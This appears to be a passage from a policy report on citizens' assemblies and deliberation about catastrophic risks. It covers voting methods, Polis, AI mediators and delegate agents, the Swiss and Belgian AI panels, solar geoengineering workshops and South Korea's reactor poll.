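None of these methods makes participants care about people who will live after them, but deliberation might. Elstub and Escobar point out that assembly members don't have to win elections, and cite Kulha and colleagues (2021), among others, for the view that assemblies can bring in the voices of future generations. They add that critics contest such claims. MacKenzie and Caluwaerts (2021) tested a narrower claim in an experiment on climate policy, and found that people who had deliberated were more supportive of accepting costs now.

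The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo advocates an approach called Future Design, in which some participants speak for people not yet born. In a laboratory experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more money for the next group. When one member was assigned to represent future generations, 60 per cent of groups chose to leave more money, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member. In the town of Yahaba, groups of residents who planned as if they were living in 2060 tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans than groups who spoke as themselves.

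These results are encouraging, but the game involved small sums of money, and only a few small groups took part in Yahaba. People who are told to speak for the future may also choose differently because they are following instructions. Organisers could reduce this problem by having members play the role for an hour and then vote as themselves, and by running a second panel without the exercise for comparison. Future people may also want more than safety, so a member who speaks for 2060 might reasonably ask for faster medical research, including research that carries some risk.

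### Dangerous and secret information

Information hazards restrict what organisers can put in a briefing, even when they want to be open. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the main 2022 tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens because its funders were concerned about information hazards. Participants in the main rounds therefore had no forecasts of this risk to argue over, although it is one of the dangers that most worry specialists.

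A specialist in the relevant kind of security should be the first to read a mini-public's briefing. The drafting team can usually describe a danger by its effects, such as how many people might fall ill and how long a vaccine would take, without explaining how someone would cause it. Witnesses need the same instructions, because a participant may ask for dangerous information without realising it. A witness who declines to answer should say so openly, and the organisers should record the question and the general reason for the refusal.

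Secret evidence, such as intelligence about another country's weapons, is harder to handle because officials may also withhold it to avoid embarrassment. Organisers could seek security clearance for every participant, but this would take months and exclude some people the lottery had selected. A more practical option is for two or three cleared reviewers who disagree about the policy to read the evidence and confirm that the public summary is fair, though participants still have to trust the reviewers.

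Withholding information also weakens the result. Participants cannot question a claim they haven't seen, and a minister who dislikes their advice can reply that they didn't know the full facts. Organisers can limit the damage by telling participants what kind of information is missing and who decided to withhold it. The panel can then make its advice conditional. It might recommend that a laboratory close if confidential inspections find a particular kind of failure, and that an independent inspector confirm publicly whether they found one.

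## Turning discussion into recommendations

After hearing the evidence, a panel still has to write recommendations that most of its members accept and that an official can carry out. This is difficult because people agree more easily on vague recommendations than on specific ones.

### From small groups to a final text

Members usually start in small groups, where a facilitator keeps them on the subject and invites quiet members to speak. It helps if everyone writes down their view before anyone speaks, because otherwise the first speaker may set the terms of the discussion. The groups then bring their proposals to a plenary session of the whole panel, which merges duplicates and finds contradictions.

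A hundred people are too many to draft text together, so a few members or the organisers' staff write a first draft. If staff write it, members should be able to trace each recommendation to notes from the small groups. The draft then goes back to the groups for amendments. The plenary should vote on disputed amendments before it votes on the whole text. Otherwise, members will have to reject a recommendation they mostly like to remove one clause.

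A test vote during drafting shows which recommendations need more work. Benton County's *Consensus Polling Refresher* (2023), written for a local workgroup in the United States, describes such a vote. The facilitator states a proposal, and each voting member answers "one", "two" or "three", where "one" means full support. The group has reached consensus when every member supports the proposal or can live with it. Until then, the facilitator uses the answers to see whose concerns to explore next.

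Members who lose the final vote can write a minority statement. The statement should give the number of people who signed it, their reasons for disagreeing and the evidence that would change their minds. Reber (2025) argues in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that consensus is only one good outcome and that a disagreement can also be of high quality. Recording the disagreement matters for catastrophic risks because it may take decades to learn which side was right, and a later government might need the losing side's reasons.

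### What a vote tells a minister

Suppose a panel of 40 ranks the three options for advanced AI from the earlier example: reporting to a regulator, independent tests before release, and a 12-month pause in training.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Pause | Tests | Reporting |
| 14 | Reporting | Tests | Pause |
| 10 | Tests | Reporting | Pause |

If each member had a single vote, the pause would win with 16 votes, and the minister might not realise that the other 24 members liked it least. When the options are compared in pairs, tests win, beating the pause by 24 to 16 and reporting by 26 to 14, despite having the fewest first choices. A minister can therefore see from a ranking which compromise is available.

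Sometimes no option beats every other option head to head. For example, tests may beat reporting, reporting may beat the pause, and the pause may beat tests. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, in which each option beats the next. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and the winner is the option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

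Members can rank three options and dislike all of them, so the panel should also hold a yes-or-no vote on the winner. A simple majority shows the minister which side was larger, but in a 21 to 19 vote, one change of mind would have produced a tie. If the panel requires 80 per cent, or 32 of 40 votes, the minister can be more confident that people with different starting views accept the measure.

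A supermajority rule can let nine members block a recommendation that the other 31 support. The status quo then continues, which for a neglected catastrophic risk may mean doing nothing. Organisers should publish the votes on failed recommendations too, so that a minister doesn't mistake 31 to 9 in favour for public opposition.

A transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of conversations, describes a threshold that varies with the size of the two camps. A statement needs support equal to the whole larger camp plus half the smaller one, which is 80 per cent when the camps split 60 to 40 and 90 per cent when they split 80 to 20. The larger camp can't pass a statement alone, but the smaller the opposing camp, the fewer people it takes to block one. That seems hard to justify if the measure would protect everyone.

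### Writing a usable recommendation

A usable recommendation specifies who should act, what they should do, by when, at what cost, and when the measure lapses. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard to score statements from one to five. A pure principle scores one, a direction without specifics two, and a concrete proposal that lacks a necessary detail three. A commitment that names the actor and the binding details scores four, and a drafted policy five.

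"The government should do more to prevent engineered pandemics" would score one or two. A panel could rewrite it like this, with figures invented for the example:

> By 31 December 2028, the health department should require every laboratory to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The department should spend up to £4 million a year on inspections and test orders. The rule should lapse on 31 December 2033 unless an independent review finds that suppliers stop at least 90 per cent of the test orders.

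The health department can now see that the recommendation is meant for it, and the finance ministry can see what it would have to pay. The lapse condition depends on test orders rather than on whether a pandemic occurs, because most years pass without one whether or not the rule works.

Few panel members can estimate what inspections cost, so officials should supply a range before the vote. The panel should also vote on the aim separately from the details. Then, if £4 million turns out to be too little, the minister will still know that the panel wanted screening.

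More specific recommendations may lose some support. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement and had two language models judge the results. For usability, the judges gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a statement written by an AI model told to be specific, and 2.2 and 1.5 to a statement chosen by ranked voting.

Low and colleagues conclude that usable statements represent the participants less well, but their two judges disagreed about how much. The first judge rated the specific statement more representative than an ordinary AI summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, against 62 per cent for the voted statement. The second judge's figures were 87 and 93 per cent, which would mean that a panel loses little by being specific.

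### Measuring changes of opinion

To find out whether deliberation changed opinions, organisers put the same questions to the panel and to a control group, before and after the meetings. The effect is then:

effect = (panel after − panel before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for DNA screening rises from 45 to 65 per cent in the panel and from 45 to 55 per cent in the control group, perhaps because a laboratory accident was in the news. Deliberation would then account for about 10 points of the panel's 20-point rise. The best control group is chosen at random from the people who volunteered for the panel, since volunteers differ from people who did not volunteer.

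The same reasoning applies to the wording of a proposal. *Beyond Majority* reports that 58.1 per cent of respondents to a second survey agreed with a reworded proposition, but it does not attribute this result to the rewording, because no group answered the original version at the same time.

Averages can also hide changes in opinion. If ten members move towards a ban and ten move away from it, overall support stays the same, so organisers need to compare each person's answers before and after the discussion. Reber suggests checking whether participants justify their claims as well as whether their positions change. A large shift for which participants give few reasons may be conformity.

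A control group can't show whether members moved because of the evidence or because the organisers steered them. One check is to assign members to tables at random and rotate the facilitators. If opinions keep moving the same way at whichever table a particular facilitator runs, the organisers should find out why. Another check is to compare the draft with the notes from the tables. Reber would ask whether an AI-written summary gives more space to certain ideas or groups of citizens, and the question is just as useful for one written by people.

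Speaking time is a first test of whether one member dominates a table. At a table of eight, an equal share is 12.5 per cent, so someone who speaks for 40 per cent of the time deserves attention, though they may just be answering questions about their job. A better sign of dominance is that tables repeatedly reach conclusions closer to their most talkative member's original view than to anyone else's.

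### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis, open-source software first developed in 2012, collects opinions from far more people than could meet in one room. Participants see short statements one at a time and answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to each other. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran five Polis conversations alongside its meetings, with more than 5,000 participants.

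The software groups people who vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and reduces the row to two coordinates that keep as much as possible of the difference between people. It then looks for clusters on the resulting map. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis finds statements that every cluster tends to support. For each group, it calculates:

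(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results together. The added numbers give a group with no votes yet a neutral value of one half. Suppose there are two groups of 20, and everybody votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 15 | 15 | 75% | 16/22 × 16/22 = 0.53 |
| Second statement | 20 | 10 | 75% | 21/22 × 11/22 = 0.48 |

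The first statement scores higher because its support is spread evenly. A small group can have a much larger effect. If 100 people in one group all agree with a statement and five in another all disagree, the statement scores only 0.14, despite 95 per cent support overall.

The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had divided the same 40 people so that each group contained 15 supporters of the second statement, that statement would also have scored 0.53. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, gives reasons for caution about the groups. The software always forms between two and five groups, so it will divide even a public that mostly agrees. Each calculation also starts from the previous one, so the order of events can affect the result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that history, the number of groups changed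 in 42 of 112 conversations.

Organisers also influence the result. They wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation, and rejected nearly half of all the statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls Polis "minimally reflective", which seems fair given that participants usually spent about four minutes voting in their first session.

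Polis is therefore more useful for finding statements that a panel should examine than for replacing the panel. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. They could try grouping participants in several ways and take forward the statements that score well in every grouping.

### An AI mediator

Language models can combine both votes and free-form opinions. The best-known experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in Britain. The mediator, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, was built on Chinchilla, a model now several generations old.

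Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. One AI model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these themselves, criticised the winner in private and then ranked revised versions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election.

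In the 2024 experiments, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, and the comparison covered only first drafts, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator.

The results on opinion change are more interesting because Tessler and colleagues had a comparison group. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points after mediation but did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But Tessler and colleagues recruited these people separately, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

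The researchers also checked whether the system steered groups towards one side. Groups that saw more statements leaning one way did not clearly move further in that direction. People holding the minority view made up 29 per cent of an average divided group. Their views had a matching weight in the first statements and a weight of 36 per cent in the versions revised after members' criticism.

In 2023, a sample of 200 people resembling the British population used the system in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. That would be a serious problem on a subject such as engineered pandemics.

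*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A panel could reduce this problem by using the AI's text only as a first draft for members to amend, and by letting the minority write its own statement.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

Newer systems also automate the discussion. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins debates on its own schedule, where it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed statements and sometimes adds one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that most likely misrepresented them.

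When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. The opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The interview group had only 33 opinions, but the pattern suggests that agents were partly expressing the language model's usual views. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had ever revised one of their agent's opinions.

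In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested delegation more formally. They began with simulated people, whose agents wrote policies on how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round, so the researchers asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. The agents then disagreed, as members of a human panel probably would if they had to include costs in their recommendations.

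In 5,947 of these budget discussions, agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Claude Opus 5 gained more than four rivals, and Mistral Large gained less. Citizens could therefore lose influence because of which company's agent they chose.

746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an interview and then sent an agent to speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

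Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and on the ten-point ratings agents closed only a little over half the gap. No participant talked to another human in any of the three processes, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with an assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

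The main objection to delegation is that no person has deliberated. Low and colleagues accept that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through reasoning, and say it is an open question whether agents can do this for absent users. In the budget experiment, people's own allocations moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points after sending an agent and 15.4 after taking part directly. But no control group answered twice without either process, so some of this movement may only reflect that people often give slightly different answers to the same question.

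*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists further concerns about AI stand-ins for citizens, including manipulation and the surveillance that detailed personal profiles make possible. In the budget experiment, 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system to gain influence.

Anthis and colleagues argue that agents could discuss technical subjects for which people would need long training, or confidential information that a government can't show to the public. Both uses would be attractive for catastrophic risks, but they are also where users would find it hardest to notice an agent's bad reasoning. Agents seem more useful before a panel meets, when organisers could use them to find objections to a draft question or briefing. A minister who receives conclusions from agents alone should treat those conclusions as a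 model's prediction of what people might say.

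## What citizens have concluded about advanced AI and solar geoengineering

Advanced AI and solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, could both affect people everywhere, and some of the effects might be irreversible. Researchers have asked small groups of citizens to discuss each. The groups that discussed AI wrote mostly about jobs, deception and access, and said little about the possibility of people losing control of AI systems.

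### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. It asked them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they could spend four days in an assembly. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered and 177 of them volunteered. A weighted lottery then picked 40. The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and paid for it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz.

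The lottery corrected some of the volunteer bias. University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the assembly. But only a tenth of the people invited had answered, and the organisers suspect the technical subject put off some who didn't feel familiar with AI.

The assembly met on the first and third weekends of November. On the first weekend, members heard Marcel Salathé of the AI Center explain how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. They also questioned two members of the national parliament and a speaker from the association CH++. Small groups then identified eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend, members reduced these to five, set objectives for each and drafted proposals, which staff edited on a large screen while everyone watched. Members settled some choices by vote,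 but the report gives no vote counts. It refers to 20 proposals, but its English translation numbers only 19.

Because the questionnaire asked about six possible problems, the answers can be set beside the proposals.

| Problem | Respondents who were very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
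| Disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) | 77% | A label that certifies human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection for all ages |
| AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | Nothing specific |
| Job losses | 59% | Money for retraining, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | A law on ethical practice and an independent body to audit compliance |

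Slightly more respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI than about job losses, yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to controlling AI. The gap between the two concerns was wider when respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Judging from the published figures, about 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17 per cent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. If the 40 members resembled the people who answered the questionnaire, around 25 of them were very concerned about uncontrollable AI when they arrived.

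Members did mention control in their preamble, which the organisers compiled from spontaneous remarks at the end. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they objected to AI making decisions in their place and asked for limits on how far it can decide autonomously. They seem to have meant everyday dependence, since they also asked people to keep human friends and to stay free not to use AI. None of the proposals specifies which decisions AI should not make.

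Several things could explain the gap. People may tick "uncontrollable AI" on a list without holding a strong view about it. Judging by the report, the talks covered data, energy, open models, digital sovereignty and regulation, and none was about loss of control. Members also had to write proposals for Swiss society and politicians, who can fund retraining but have little power over the foreign companies that build the most capable models. The assembly also dropped one of its eight clusters as a separate theme, and the report doesn't name it.

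### Whether other groups raised loss of control

Members of Belgium's panel on AI had even more freedom to choose their subject. The foreign ministry organised the panel during the country's 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU. Its staff and contractors sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 acceptances and selected 60 people, who met over three weekends between February and April. They had to consider how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

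The organisers worried that a lecture on AI's main challenges would impose a framework on the panel, so they started with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, asked members what came to mind, and had guest speakers respond to their answers. They also left out explanations of how the technology works. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, sets out the panel's nine messages. These cover work, education, monopolies, the environment, deepfakes and human contact, among other subjects, but none is about AI escaping human control.

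Some members had large dangers in mind. A poem in the introduction by one of them, Jonny, compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel also cited international agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents for global agreements on AI. But the agreements it wanted would cover ethics, including basic rules for AI in armed conflict, and AI's effect on the climate and social justice. The panel used "losing control" to mean that Europe could lose its say over which AI products foreign companies develop.

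This open method still influenced what people discussed. After spending the first afternoon trying out tools for health care, job placement and the media, participants probably thought next about doctors, jobs and news. An earlier assembly of 40 randomly selected Americans had a narrower task. According to Brookings, it met online for eight days and considered harms from AI in administration, health, search and face recognition. Its members were very unlikely to prioritize a danger unrelated to those uses.

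An exercise from June 2023 did include loss of control on its list. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how the organisers recruited 1,000 Americans to match the population on age, gender, income and region. A website showed participants two statements at a time about making AI safe, and they picked the one they preferred. They could also add their own statements. Each statement's score depended on how often it won. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

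The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, which they ranked by average score. The top three concerned how to manage AI, through oversight, public understanding and governance. Misuse, which included disinformation and help with making weapons, came fourth. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. Social and economic effects, such as job losses, came ninth, and ethics and behaviour, which included privacy, came eleventh.

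The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements, so sixth place does not show that participants raised the danger unprompted. They also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", so the ranking can't show how many people wanted AI development to stop. The 1,000 participants did not deliberate, although six later joined a discussion with OpenAI. One of the six feared that governments and other people would come to rely on AI in making decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project quotes the participant as saying that this "will make us lose control over our life", even if AI made the better decisions.

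Experts rank the dangers differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on 272 experts who rated the severity of 24 listed risks over three rounds in late 2025. They placed dangerous AI capabilities among the likely sources of the five most severe harms in the next five years. But neither the Swiss nor the Belgian organisers asked their members to rate a list of risks by severity.

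When organisers name loss of control, people tend to rank it in the middle or higher, and ahead of jobs, but they rarely write a recommendation about it if they have to think of it themselves. An organiser could test this directly by giving half the tables an open question and the other half a list that includes loss of control.

### The limits people asked for

The Swiss assembly and the Belgian panel both wanted more public money for AI research, and binding rules mainly for particular uses of AI. Neither asked for a pause in AI development, and the Belgians feared that global agreements could slow Europe down while other powers moved ahead.

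The Belgian panel wanted people to be involved throughout any high-risk decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan, and not just to approve the result. It said AI should not prescribe medicine by itself. In war, the panel would accept a decision by a machine if people controlled the data that went into it and remained responsible for the outcome. It also proposed that the EU be able to inspect training data and force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules. These powers could help against catastrophic risks, although the panel was thinking of misuse and European values.

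The most specific demand concerned deception. Members were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI uses by risk, treated deepfakes as low risk, and they wanted them moved to the high-risk category. The Swiss proposal was a voluntary "Swiss valid" label for human-made work, with a tamper-proof signature. In the Swiss questionnaire, 90 per cent of respondents had agreed that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine.

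Even people who sign up to discuss AI risk may not agree on limits. Project Save the World, a peace group, ran a five-week inquiry for its members in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that the group could not choose participants by lottery. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* reports that members called for clear labelling of AI but disagreed about open weights, which some favoured because they would spread control over AI more widely.

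The Swiss objection to AI as a "master" isn't universal either. The Collective Intelligence Project later surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample does not represent any country's population.

### Changes of attitude and official replies

Belgian members answered the same questions before and after the panel, on a scale from 1 to 5:

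| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end. The Belgian report presents its figures as confirmation that panels transform people, but it gives no figures for a control group. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated. They may equally have come to like AI more because they had tried useful products and heard less about severe failures. The fall in concern about employment is especially hard to interpret because the panel still made work the subject of its first message.

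Almost everyone on the Belgian panel approved all nine messages. The report gives the reasons for the few abstentions and votes against, but not how many there were. One member opposed making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage because it is unclear whether the polluter is the developer or the user. Others thought the panel knew too little about economics to include that message, and according to the text, members had not reached a fully developed view.

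The panel presented its report on 25 May 2024, four days after the Council of the EU had approved the AI Act and too late to change it. The Belgian Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024) acknowledged a gap between the Act and the members' concerns, notably about deepfakes and the environment. At the ceremony, the prime minister told members that it was "up to us to continue the work", and a vice-president of the European Commission praised a vision that could inspire all levels of government. Neither speaker accepted or rejected any particular message from the panel, judging by the Belgian Presidency's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The presidency's coordinator was pleased that the report did not express "fear of a technology that will overwhelm us".

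OpenAI's reply to the American exercise was more specific. The highest-ranked statement warned against relying too much on something people don't understand, and OpenAI agreed that this problem needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of the reply mostly described work OpenAI was already doing. In Switzerland, the organiser was a research centre with no power to adopt the proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report a "compass" for policymakers and civil society, but this does not oblige anyone to respond to it.

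### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, a high layer of the atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight. This could lower temperatures quickly, but it could also change rainfall, and it would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. If a government suddenly stopped spraying after many years, the warming that the particles had prevented would return fast. One country could start spraying alone and affect the weather everywhere.

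In 2011 a publicly funded project called SPICE planned to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon about a kilometre above the ground, which would not have affected the climate. *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops in three cities where British researchers discussed the plan with about 30 people. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of ever using stratospheric aerosols.

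Although the workshop participants had consented to the test, the research council responsible postponed it in 2011, and the project's leaders cancelled it the following year. They cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. A small workshop about one harmless test could not settle these questions about who controls a technology and who profits from it.

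*Living the global social experiment* (Macnaghten and Szerszynski, 2013) describes British focus groups on solar geoengineering. Participants' acceptance depended on whether scientists could foresee the side effects and whether political institutions could govern the technology fairly. They doubted that either condition would hold. These conditions are much harder to satisfy than the Belgian panel's demand for a doctor's involvement, because they concern the whole world and might take decades to check.

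People in poorer, hotter countries may judge the balance differently. *Public perceptions on solar geoengineering from focus groups in 22 countries* (Low, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions in the global North and South. Participants in the South tended to be more hopeful about the technology, but they also worried about unequal power over its use. Focus groups are shorter than citizens' assemblies and usually write no joint recommendations, so the findings reflect first reactions more than settled judgements. They are still a good reason not to assume that British workshops represent the views of people in other countries.

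The clearest difference from the AI panels is that participants distinguished between researching solar geoengineering and using it. People who would allow a small test could still refuse deployment. The Swiss and Belgian members made no similar distinction for AI, and asked for both more research and more useful applications. One possible explanation is that AI is more familiar, since 87 per cent of the Swiss respondents had already used an AI tool, whereas nobody uses solar geoengineering in daily life. Its only purpose is to reduce another danger, so participants have fewer everyday benefits to weigh against the risk.

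The questions differed just as much. The geoengineering researchers presented one proposed climate intervention and asked whether it was acceptable. The AI organisers asked about an entire field that includes medical scans and homework. The difference in caution therefore doesn't show which danger the public considers greater. It suggests that people will discuss worldwide and irreversible effects when organisers ask about them, but may not when asked a broad question about a familiar technology. This pattern is worth testing, but assemblies of 40 and 60 members are too small to estimate what Swiss or Belgian people think.

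### Assemblies that have not met

In December 2025, the Irish parliament's joint committee on AI first called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology. The call was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The Society for Computers and Law's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* gives the assembly's purpose as public dialogue and "democratic input on AI policy and ethics".

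In April 2026 the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Irish government, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) that experts alone cannot determine AI's role, and that the public should debate which values to protect, which trade-offs to accept and where to draw "red lines". The government welcomed the paper, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026), but this does not commit it to holding an assembly.

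The committee repeated its call on 9 June, six months after the first, which the government had not acted on. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, cites teenagers' worries about work and online safety and an estimate that AI could affect up to 40 per cent of Irish jobs. An assembly set up for those reasons would probably spend most of its time on employment and children. If the government also wants advice on severe accidents or loss of control, it will have to add them to a remit that already has to cover digitalisation and technology in general.

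In Britain, a University of Edinburgh report calls for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper funding and a continuing role in decisions. The proposal came from a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The participants were stakeholders, so their support for a standing body shows what interested people and organisations wanted rather than what a cross-section of the public would choose. The Odyssean Institute's assembly on AI is a single trial, so it would not meet the request for a permanent body.

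In a narrower process, about 65 Brussels residents will discuss responsible digital technology in autumn 2026 at the region's fourth citizens' climate assembly, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026). They will advise the regional government on a sustainable and fair digital transition, so they are more likely to discuss energy use and access than loss of control over AI.

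## Routes from a recommendation to a binding decision

The Swiss and Belgian panels on AI gave their reports to politicians who were not obliged to act on them. A recommendation becomes binding only when somebody with legal authority turns it into an order, a law, a rule or a contract. Organisers should know who that person is before they recruit participants, because a minister who can sign an order may be unable to change a law.

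| Route | Who acts | What makes the result binding | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge made beforehand | A president, minister or governor | The leader's order, and until then only the leader's reputation | The leader breaks the pledge, or a successor changes the policy |
| Parliamentary committee | Legislators, then the government | A law | The committee rewrites the advice, or the government delays the bill |
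| Duty to respond | A government or parliament | The law obliges them to answer but not to agree | They answer politely and do nothing |
| Agency decision | Officials with delegated powers | A licence, regulation or spending decision | Their superiors overrule them, or circumstances change |
| Fast legislation | A ministry drafts a bill and parliament passes it | A law | No ministry or majority wants the bill |
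| Public purchasing | Government buyers | The terms of a contract | Suppliers do without the contracts, or a new government changes the terms |

Voters can also decide directly in a referendum. In Ireland, parliament can still block this route, because it has to pass a bill before voters can amend the constitution. Referendums suit recommendations that can be put as a single yes-or-no question, but few plans for pandemics or AI can be.

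### South Korea's pledge

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and cancel two unfinished reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was 28.8 per cent complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). In June, Moon's cabinet decided to suspend the work and put the question to a deliberative poll. Moon promised that his administration would follow the result "no matter what", according to *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017).

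A nine-member commission surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 participants from those who volunteered. Participedia, an online collection of such cases, reports that the commission balanced them by gender, age and opinion of the reactors. Each side wrote its own chapter of a 70-page briefing book, and half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Specialists checked the book's numbers but not its other arguments.

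In October, 471 participants spent three days listening to both sides and discussing the issues in groups of nine or ten. Many complained that an hour was too short for each discussion, especially since they had to spend part of it agreeing on questions for the experts. Even so, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, found that the number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to about 13 over the three days. Television stations were also broadcasting debates on the reactors at the time, but such a large change in three days probably came mostly from the forum.

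When participants had to choose, 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to cancel them. On the country's longer-term policy, 53.2 per cent wanted less nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep the current level and 9.7 per cent wanted more. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) thinks the two results are consistent. Participants cared most about safety and wanted to reduce nuclear power, but apparently judged that the country could not switch to other sources immediately.

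Moon accepted the result two days later. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he asked supporters of his campaign pledge to do the same. Work resumed in November. The government had stopped the work itself, so it could restart it without a new law.

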